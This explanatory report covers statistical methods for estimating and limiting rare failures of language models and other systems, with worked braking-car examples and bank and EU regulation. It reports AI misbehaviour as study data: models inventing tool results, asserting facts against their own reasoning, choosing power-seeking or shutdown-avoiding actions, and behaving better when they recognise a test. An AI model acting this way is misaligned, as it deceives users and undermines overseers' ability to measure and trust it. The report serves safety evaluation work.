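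An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences between the two models compound quickly. If the original model is 2% less likely than the unsafe model to produce each token, the weight of a 200-token answer is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 0.018. If it is 2% more likely, the weight is 52. To keep the weights closer together, the researchers can generate only the first few tokens with the unsafe model and the rest with the original. If they switch after ten tokens, the same 2% differences give weights between 0.82 and 1.22. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at every token. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests and used them for all requests.

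The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. In one comparison, 1,000 answers from the unsafe version gave roughly the same result as 10,000 from the original.

This check works only for probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 answers. The comparison left out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, including 73% of the requests for Phi-4. One of the paper's estimates for Phi-4 is 5 × 10⁻¹², far too small to confirm by plain sampling. It could be right, or it could be too low because the unsafe version never produced the kind of harmful answer that Phi-4 is most likely to give.

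The researchers also tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (here, making up facts, such as the mating habits of an octopus that doesn't exist) in answers to harmless questions. They put 20 leading questions for each behaviour to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer on these questions. The rates in this test don't apply to ordinary chats, because the researchers chose questions likely to bring out the behaviour.

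### Ordinary rewording

Angell and colleagues then asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For some requests, rewording changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's probability on one request was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Someone who found that rewording would need about five attempts on average to get a harmful answer.

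The worst of 25 estimates is likely to be too high partly by chance, but when the researchers sampled directly from the model with the most dangerous rewordings, the results agreed with the estimates. An estimate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will handle the same request from other people. The braking car's chance of failure is similarly sensitive to speed. It rises by a factor of about 1,500, from one in 28,000 to one in 19, when the car's speed on the wet road rises from 15 to 18 m/s.

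### Failures that depend on one number in the prompt

Failures can also be concentrated on a few prompts. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied models that almost never get school maths problems wrong. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They took nine word problems and varied the names and numbers in each to make about 100,000 versions. For every version, they used a majority vote over several answers, which removed most random errors and left the prompts on which a model fails regularly.

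Many of these failures shared a single detail. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when one of the fractions was 2/7. In one example, the model multiplied 84 by 2/7 and got 12 instead of 24. In another problem, an area of 35 accounted for 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Kim and colleagues used this pattern to choose their tests. Their program starts by drawing every name and number with equal probability. After each round, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures. It uses importance weights to correct the final estimate. It also draws at least a tenth of the final tests from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed 10, which prevents a few extreme weights from dominating the estimate.

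The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on one problem with a vote over 16 answers. With four answers per vote, the saving on the same problem was a factor of 1.06. Most of the other savings were less than tenfold. The method helps most when failures are concentrated on a few values, and voting over more answers concentrates them further.

Most of the failure rates in the paper were well above one in 100,000, despite its title. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed about 25 times per 100,000 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 61 times, although both would score more than 99.9% on an ordinary test. In some cases a million draws produced no failure, which gives an upper bound of about 5 per million on the failure rate. But the researchers saved computing time by drawing the answers from a stored pool of 16 to 40 per version, so the draws couldn't include a mistake that was missing from the pool.

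### From 1,000 tested queries to 100,000 untested ones

Unlike the problem versions in Kim and colleagues' work, the queries that users will type can't all be listed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability (the probability that a query produces a given behavior) in a much larger set. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

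Researchers first measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and rank the queries by p. Let Q(n) be the value of p that only one query in n exceeds. With 1,000 test queries, the highest p roughly estimates Q(1,000) and the tenth highest roughly estimates Q(100). To forecast Q(100,000), they have to extrapolate from the pattern in these estimates.

A straight line through the probabilities themselves could rise above 1, so the method converts each one to a score:

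ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, and 50% has a score of 0.37. The score has no upper limit, and any score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

The next step comes from **extreme value theory**, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three families of curves. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores lead to the Gumbel family, for which the chance of exceeding x is

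S(x) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the position of the curve and β its spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is a very small number ε, and 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε. Taking logarithms gives

ln S(x) ≈ −x/β + μ/β

This is a straight line. The same line describes the highest scores of individual queries, so the researchers write it as ln S(ψ) = aψ + b and fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. By definition, one query in n exceeds the level they want, so they set S to 1/n:

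−ln n = aψ + b, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

The last line of the paper's derivation has the wrong sign in front of b. Finally, the formula p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts the forecast score ψ back into a probability.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 queries is 1% and the tenth highest is 0.1%. For simplicity, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten highest values.

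| Number of queries n | Score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.93 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | −1.53 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | −1.12 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −0.72 | 13% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −0.31 | 26% (forecast) |

A test with one answer to each of the 1,000 queries could easily have found no failures. But the forecast implies that a million users' queries would probably include one that the model answers harmfully about a quarter of the time.

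The same line gives two other measures of risk. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, one query in 100,000 exceeds 13%. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

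### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the actual results for up to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p. In another experiment, they used 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to assign Claude 3.5 Sonnet various assistant roles. The model then chose between two actions, one of which involved, for example, seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

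The table converts the paper's average logarithmic errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Error with the ten highest scores | Error with the log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, dangerous topics | 47 | 235 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous topics | 6 | 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous topics (from 1,000 queries) | 19 | 330 |
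| Behaviour frequency, choice of actions | 11 | 12,600 |

The baseline does badly because typical queries determine most of its shape. In the behaviour-frequency tests on dangerous topics, its error even grew with more data.

A typical error of a factor of 47 is still large. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of 10 in 72% of cases, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 2,500 on average to produce an error that high. Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of 10.

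Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method underestimated the highest elicitation probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Even a perfect estimate of Q(n) would be too low about 63% of the time, because the highest of n queries exceeds Q(n) that often. The 34% rate therefore suggests that the method tends to overestimate Q(n), although Jones and colleagues compare it with a rate of 50% for an unbiased method. In another experiment, the overestimate grew as they forecast further ahead.

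For most of these results, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of judging complete answers. This misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but these probabilities were mostly much higher, which leaves less room for a large error.

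Angell and colleagues replaced the shortcut with their importance-sampling estimates. They split the 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to forecast the worst result in the other 70%. If a share F of requests has a probability below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. If F is 99.9% and n is 5,000, that chance is 99.3%. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and rewordings of the same request appeared in both.

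*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecast during training, so that a small set of tasks is enough to predict an agent's worst case in deployment.

### Replaying real conversations

A forecast made from invented queries may not hold for queries from real users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used past ChatGPT conversations instead. Their method, Deployment Simulation, cuts a conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Grader models check the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and the share of replies that show each behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

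The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. About 700,000 of them took place after the release of GPT-5.4 and provided the actual failure rates used to check the forecast for that model.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The paper doesn't state that figure, but its table for GPT-5.4 gives almost the same median. Some of the results, per 100,000 replies, were:

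| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or misstated tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Presented facts as true against its own reasoning | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Asked for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | 45.0 |
| Used a web browser as a calculator and presented it as a search | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

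The forecast for tool results was very accurate, given that the rate had more than tripled from the previous model. But the forecast for browser use was too low by a factor of 21 and predicted a fall when the rate rose. The nine largest errors among the 20 behaviours were underestimates, so a developer who relied on the median error would be too optimistic about the behaviours that matter most.

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. Deployment Simulation was more accurate than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average by the scoring rule the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the assumption for 8 of them, but a developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be. The researchers also revised the forecasts after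 GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the real rates.

Most of the large errors seem fixable. When the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, the results still differed from its real behaviour, probably because the simulation software differed from the live system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21.

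The method's limit for rare behaviour is harder to overcome. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The study had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three earlier models, and a sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000. If none appears, the rule of three shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 67,000. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, a rate of one in 200,000 means 5,000 failures a day. Eshra and colleagues also give this limit as a reason for using rare-event methods.

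Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could replay more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correct for the uneven sample, as in importance sampling. This would help only if past conversations include the kind of prompt that causes the failure.

### Users, judges and access

| Method | Assumption about prompts | What counts as a failure | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
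| Unsafe version of the model (Angell and colleagues) | A fixed list of requests | A judge model's verdict | The model's weights |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries | Mostly one target sentence or keyword | Token probabilities, or many answers per query |
| Deployment Simulation (Williams and colleagues) | New users write much as recent ones did | A grader's verdict, sometimes based on the model's reasoning | Private conversation logs |
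| Learned sampling (Kim and colleagues) | Every version of a problem is equally likely | A wrong final answer | Only the model's answers |

None of these assumptions fits an attacker who changes tactics after every refusal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and leave changes in the query distribution to later work. A new feature can also change what ordinary people ask. Deployment Simulation's published rates exclude business accounts, conversations with attached files and use through OpenAI's API.

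An exact answer to a maths problem is easy to check, but a grader of harmful content can make mistakes that go unnoticed when the forecast is compared with the measured rate. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release. If those graders miss half of all hateful replies, the forecast and the measured rate will match, but both will be half the true rate.

Outside researchers can use Kim and colleagues' method on any commercial model and Angell and colleagues' method on any model with public weights. Outside researchers can't normally get recent ChatGPT logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error across three releases rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, a surprisingly small increase for such old data. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models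 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its probability estimates could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast, as Angell and colleagues' estimates already have been.

### When the model can tell that it is a test

A model may behave better if it recognises a test. It receives only the prompt and its surrounding context, so if these are identical in testing and real use, its elicitation probability is the same. But test prompts often look different from real ones. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge whether each conversation in a large set was a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

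With Angell and colleagues' method, a very precise estimate for a benchmark request may therefore not apply to a more natural version of it, and extra samples would only make the benchmark estimate more precise. In Jones and colleagues' method, the error carries over into the forecast. Suppose the model in the worked example recognised the test queries, and its elicitation probabilities on real ones were ten times as high, at 10% and 1%. The correct forecast for 100,000 queries would then be 56% instead of 13%. Kim and colleagues' results are probably the least affected, since a model is unlikely to answer a maths problem differently in a test.

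Deployment Simulation makes tests harder to recognize because its prompts are real, but models can still recognize a test from how the tools respond. A comment in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* notes that models sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error, in real use as well as in simulations. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' replies. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original conversation, the matching code and records of earlier tool replies, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

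Realistic prompts are hardest to get for the rarest failures. A sample of ordinary conversations will contain few or no prompts that cause a one-in-ten-million failure, so testers have to write or search for them, and a model may recognise those prompts as tests more easily than prompts from ordinary conversations.

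## Setting a limit on tail risk and acting on the results

To decide whether to release a product, a company needs both a measured failure rate and a limit on how many failures are acceptable. It is better to set the limit before the results arrive, because a team that has spent two years on a model can easily talk itself into accepting whatever rate the test produces.

### From a risk appetite to a risk limit

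An organisation's **risk appetite** is the amount and kind of risk it has decided to accept in pursuit of its aims. Boards often express it in words, such as "we have a very low appetite for injuries caused by our software", but no test can show whether a car complies with that sentence. A **risk limit** is a measurable threshold that puts the appetite into practice. The makers of the braking car might write theirs like this:

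| Part of the limit | Braking car |
|---|---|
| Loss | A collision with a pedestrian |
| Measure | Expected collisions per million encounters, under the stated mix of speeds and road surfaces |
| Threshold | 300 |
| Confidence | The 95% upper bound must be below the threshold |
| Exceptions | Only the board's safety committee, in writing, for at most 90 days |

The threshold of 300 is invented, like the car's other numbers. A real company might set its threshold at a fraction of the rate at which attentive human drivers hit pedestrians in similar encounters.

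If any of these parts is missing, people can argue about the result after the test. Without a stated confidence, engineers can disagree about whether an estimate of 290 passes. If nobody has named who may grant exceptions, the project manager who needs to meet the launch date may end up granting them. The choice of loss also matters, since under this limit a bump at walking pace and a fatal impact each count as one collision.

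### Expected loss, value at risk and CVaR

When losses differ in size, the limit should use a measure that takes size into account. **Expected loss** is the average loss over all cases. **Value at risk** (VaR) at level β is the smallest loss x such that at least a share β of cases lose x or less. **Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − β share of cases, such as the worst 1% when β is 99%.

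Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, write all three in terms of the quantile function F⁻¹(p), which gives the loss at position p when all cases are in order from the smallest loss to the largest:

expected loss = ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dp

VaR = F⁻¹(β)

CVaR = (1/(1 − β)) ∫ F⁻¹(p) dp, with p running from β to 1

Suppose model A loses 10 in 1% of cases, model B loses 1,000 in 0.01% of cases, and neither loses anything the rest of the time.

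| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VaR at 99% | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 10 |
| VaR at 99.9% | 10 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 10 | 100 |

In a million cases, model B has 100 losses of 1,000 each. The worst 1% is 10,000 cases, 9,900 of which have no loss, so the average loss is 10. The worst 0.1% is 1,000 cases, with an average loss of 100.

VaR at 99.9% makes model B look safer than model A because it leaves out losses beyond that percentile. CVaR includes them, but the result depends on how much of the tail is averaged, and the two models look identical when it is averaged over the worst 1% of outcomes. A company that could absorb any number of losses of 10 but would go bankrupt after one loss of 1,000 should average over a smaller, more extreme part of the tail.

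### Bounds that hold for any distribution

The further into the tail a company looks, the fewer test results it has to work with. In 1,000 test cases, the worst 0.1% is a single case. Model B would produce no loss in about 90% of tests of this size, and the obvious estimate of its CVaR would then be zero.

Snell and colleagues calculate an upper bound on CVaR without assuming any particular distribution of losses. They sort the losses from n tests and, for each position in the list, calculate a limit on the share of future cases that could be worse. For the largest loss, the rule of three gives a limit of about 0.3% after 1,000 tests. Snell and colleagues choose the limits so that all of them hold together with the required confidence. They then calculate the bound from the worst losses the limits allow, using the maximum possible loss for the share of cases that could be worse than any in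 the tests.

Suppose model B can't lose more than 1,000 on any case, and it completes 1,000 tests without a loss. In the simplest version of the calculation, 0.3% of future cases might still lose 1,000 each. The bound on the worst-1% average is then 0.3 × 1,000 = 300, which is 30 times the true value. The bound on the worst-0.1% average is 1,000, so the tests haven't lowered it below the maximum loss we already assumed. To meet a limit of 20 on the worst-1% average, model B would need to complete about 15,000 tests without a loss, and it has only a 22% chance of doing so.

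The bounds are less extreme when losses are common. Snell and colleagues tested their method on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model has to name the objects. Their best upper bound on CVaR averaged 0.419, while the actual value was 0.207. An older general-purpose bound was 1.0, the largest possible loss.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound on CVaR to decide which of a language model's answers are safe to show. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates how toxic each is. The system discards every answer that scores at or above a cutoff λ and can show the user any of the others. If none are left, it declines to answer.

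To choose the cutoff, the researchers need people to rate the candidate answers for a sample of n prompts. Each prompt gets the worst human rating among the candidates that survive the cutoff, so raising λ can only leave this risk unchanged or increase it. The upper bound at each cutoff is

R̂(λ) + zσ̂(λ)/√n

where R̂ is the CVaR of the worst ratings in the sample, σ̂ measures how uncertain it is, and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The method picks the highest λ at which this bound is within the limit, provided that it is also within the limit at every lower λ.

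Because the bound uses human ratings, a poor automatic scorer doesn't invalidate the guarantee, though it does lead to a stricter cutoff and more discarded answers. The weakness is that the formula relies on a normal approximation. Chen and colleagues claim guarantees for finite samples, but their main theorem holds only in the limit as the number of rated prompts grows.

This weakness shows up in small samples. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 200 calibration cases on three tasks, including finding polyps in medical images. Over 1,000 repetitions, it kept CVaR within the limit only about 84% of the time, below the confidence level they had set. Snell and colleagues' bounds held every time but were very conservative. On MS-COCO, where the loss was the share of objects a model missed, the best of these bounds made the model list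 an average of 6.8 kinds of object per photograph.

Shi and colleagues' own method needed a list of only 3.3 and kept within the limit in 96% of repetitions. It uses the n calibration losses to divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If the calibration losses and m future losses come independently from the same distribution, every way of sharing the future losses among the bins is equally likely. With two calibration losses and two future ones, there are six arrangements, so the chance that both future losses will be larger than both calibration losses is one in six. The method treats every future loss as the largest its bin allows, calculates the CVaR for each arrangement and takes a value at least as large as the CVaR in, say, 95% of them. When there are too many arrangements to list, it uses a random sample.

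All of these methods are "distribution-free" in that the distribution of losses can have any shape, but they still require new cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. If the model is moved to another hospital or somebody starts attacking it, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Narrowing the operating region

If a product exceeds its risk limit, the simplest remedy may be to stop using it near the boundary. A **guard band** is a margin between the boundary and the edge of the region where the product may operate. On wet roads, the braking car fails above 19.8 m/s, so its makers could cap its speed there at 18 m/s (65 km/h), leaving a guard band of 1.8 m/s.

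The cap slows the car in about 16% of wet encounters, which is less than 1% of all encounters. In the basic example, where the detector always sees a pedestrian at 60 metres, the cap prevents every wet-road collision. A car at 18 m/s stops in 50.3 metres, so it would still stop in time if the sighting distance fell to 51 metres or if friction fell from 0.4 to 0.33.

The 18 m/s cap would not be enough for cars with dirty windscreens, which fail above 17.5 m/s. Those that would have gone faster than the cap would arrive at 18 m/s and still hit the pedestrian, though more slowly. If 5% of windscreens were dirty whatever the weather, there would be about 500 of these wet-road collisions in a million encounters. The makers would have to lower the cap further or make the car detect the dirt.

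### Handing over or declining to answer

The car could hand control to the driver instead of slowing down. But at 20 m/s it covers 60 metres in three seconds, and a driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 81 metres to stop on a wet road. The car therefore has to hand over when rain starts, before any pedestrian comes into view. The makers also have to test how well drivers cope, because the risk now depends on the drivers.

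In Chen and colleagues' method, a language model can decline to answer, but they point out that a model could meet any risk limit by declining every prompt. A company should therefore also limit how often the system may decline or hand over, and check which users this affects. A medical chatbot that declines 2% of questions overall might be declining half of those about rare diseases.

### Retraining

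Engineers can also try to move the boundary. Suppose retraining increases the braking car's sighting distance by 10%, from 60 metres to 66.

| Change | Wet-road collisions per million encounters | Dry-road collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,690 | 230 | about 2,900 |
| Retraining | 1,250 | 40 | about 1,290 |
| Wet-road cap | 0 | 230 | about 230 |
| Both | 0 | 40 | about 40 |

Retraining alone more than halves the number of collisions but leaves it far above the limit of 300. The speed cap alone brings the estimate below the limit but does not change the number of dry-road collisions.

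Retraining a model on its failures can make it worse on other inputs. When Biagiola and Tonella retrained a driving model on failures from a simple search, its success rate on one track fell from 56% to almost zero. After retraining, the team should repeat the boundary search and use fresh test cases, since the failures used for training no longer show how the model handles unseen cases.

### Monitoring and refusing release

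Collisions are too rare to give early warning of a problem. In 10,000 dry-road encounters, the braking car should have about 2.4 collisions, and a rise to 3.6 would go unnoticed. But it should also have about 100 encounters that leave less than 14 metres to spare. That count varies by about 10 through chance alone, so a rise to 150 would be a clear warning. However, the software fault that hides pedestrians from a slow-moving car would cause collisions without any near misses beforehand.

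Monitoring works only if somebody can act on the warning, so the company should decide in advance which readings will trigger an investigation, a lower speed cap or a recall. If none of these measures can keep the product within its limit, the company should not release it. It also should not release a product that it can't test well enough to know whether it stays within the limit, unless the people named in the limit grant an exception.

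### Checking the capped car against its limit

With the wet-road cap, only the dry-road collisions are left, and 950,000 dry encounters at a failure probability of 0.00024 give about 228. This probability came from subset simulation with 3,700 runs, whose relative error is at least 17%. For a 95% upper bound, we add 1.645 times that error:

228 × (1 + 1.645 × 0.173) ≈ 293

The car passes, but an estimate of 234 instead of 228 would have put the bound above 300.

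The 17% error is a minimum, because it ignores the correlation between samples. With the 31% error from the earlier example of correlated samples, the bound rises to about 344, so the car fails. To stay within the limit, 1,000 samples would have to be equivalent to at least about 760 independent ones.

The team could run the whole simulation three times, for a total of 11,100 runs, and average the results. Even with the 31% error per simulation, an average of 228 would then have a bound of about 294. But the team must count every simulation it has carried out. A car exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing one test by luck, and this rises to about 40% if the team repeats the test up to ten times and reports only a success.

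The calculation also assumes that the car always detects a wet road. If its sensor misses one wet encounter in 100, this adds about 27 collisions and raises the bound from 293 to 320. To keep the bound under the limit, the sensor would have to detect more than 99.7% of wet encounters.

### US guidance for banks

Banks face similar decisions when they use models to approve loans or estimate losses. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, sets out how three US agencies expect banks to manage such models. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it on 17 April 2026 to replace SR 11-7 from 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

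The agencies describe testing as a core part of developing a model. It can include trying the model on data from outside the training sample or from a different period, and comparing its results under different assumptions. The agencies expect more rigorous testing for models that are complex or affect important decisions.

They also want the people who use a model to understand its limitations. If a bank extends a model to a new purpose, it should consider analysing that use separately. If it urgently needs a model before validation is finished, it should tell those affected about the limitations and consider controls such as restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A bank could treat a boundary the same way. For example, if the data used to build its loan-loss model include no unemployment rates above 10%, the bank could require a second method beyond that point.

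Banks set their own performance thresholds and may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that persistently misses them. The agencies acknowledge that serious risk can remain even after rigorous validation, but they don't prescribe a measure of tail risk or a level of confidence. They say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against violations of the law or unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

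SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself, because the agencies consider these systems new and fast-changing. It covers other AI models, so it applies to a neural network that scores loan applications but not to a chatbot that explains the decisions. The agencies still expect a bank's general risk management to cover the excluded systems. They also planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

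This left a gap, which American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that by June, examiners were asking banks whether they had "kill switches" for AI systems. Its sources said the agencies were relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management.

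On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers generative and agentic systems under the name "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers, from Tier 4, for tools under human control that have no access to customer or financial data, to Tier 1, for systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or finances.

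A system's risk depends more on what it can do than on how advanced it is. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The OCC doesn't prescribe a scoring formula or require banks to adopt a separate risk appetite for AI.

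The OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or its behaviour changes with updates, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). This fits the evidence on elicitation probability. But the framework creates no new requirements, and a bank must still set its own limits.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU code of practice

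The European Union asks the developers of the most advanced models to decide more explicitly. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers should handle "systemic risks", the large-scale risks that such models can create. When it was published, the chapter applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

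A developer that signs has to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate can be a number, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate". The developer also defines measurable risk tiers, based on a model's capabilities, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For some risks, the developer can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

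The decision must include a safety margin, which serves the same purpose as the braking car's guard band. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out its full abilities, and for users who get around its safeguards. The developer must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

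The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, repeat the assessment, and withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Before putting a model on the market, it sends the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A company developing automatic braking could adopt the last requirement by stating, for example, that its justification no longer holds if the rain sensor misses more than 0.3% of wet encounters.

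| | SR 26-2 | OCC framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Banks' statistical models and non-generative AI | Banks' generative and agentic AI | The most advanced general-purpose models |
| Who sets the threshold | The bank | The bank, though examiners have four illustrative tiers | The developer, who must justify it to the AI Office |
| Response to excessive risk | Consider adjusting or rebuilding the model | Consider tighter limits and more oversight | Don't proceed until the risk is acceptable |
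| Legal status | Not enforceable in itself | Not enforceable in itself | Voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding law |

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The code is stricter than the US documents because developers commit not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable. But each developer defines "acceptable" for itself. A capability tier describes what a model could do, not how often it will cause harm, so it doesn't set a limit on tail risk.

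### Are tail estimates too uncertain for numerical limits?

Opponents of numerical limits can point out that the estimates are inaccurate. Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were typically off by a factor of 47, and one of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. A limit of "one in a million" means little if the estimate could be off by that much, and it can do harm if managers take it as proof of safety. A limit also gives the team a reason to choose whichever reference distribution produces the lowest estimate.

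One reply is to apply the limit to the upper bound instead of the estimate, as in the braking example. Uncertainty then counts against release, so a team that wants to pass has a reason to collect more data. The drawback is that some safe products will fail, as model B's 15,000 tests showed. Better statistical methods, such as Shi and colleagues', can reduce the number of these failures.

But an upper bound covers only sampling error. The bound of 293 for the braking car assumes that speeds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 m/s. If the standard deviation is 3.2, the car has about 500 dry-road collisions per million encounters instead of 228, and more runs under the wrong distribution wouldn't reveal this. The team can fix that error by recording a few thousand real speeds. It is much harder to check that the normal curve is still right 3.5 standard deviations from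 the mean, where nearly all the collisions happen.

Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) offers a different defence, arguing that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much risk they will accept, and that tiers provide definite thresholds for stronger precautions. A company that releases a product without a limit has also accepted some level of risk, but nobody has had to say how much. This is a good argument for writing down a limit. However, a limit doesn't make the risk estimates more accurate, so a company should publish its assumptions with its estimates and recalculate when the assumptions change.

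A company can also limit something it can measure directly. For example, it can check whether a car exceeds 18 m/s in the rain without estimating a probability. The EU code's capability tiers are similar, because a developer can test what a model can do more easily than it can predict how often people will misuse it.

This approach is most useful when no reference distribution is defensible, as with attackers. A bank may have no idea how often someone will trick its payment agent, but it can limit its losses through the agent's payments to $10,000 a day by capping the payments at that amount. Capping the loss also tightens the statistical bounds. If model B's loss in a single case could never exceed 50, the same 1,000 clean tests would bound its worst-1% average at 15 instead of 300.
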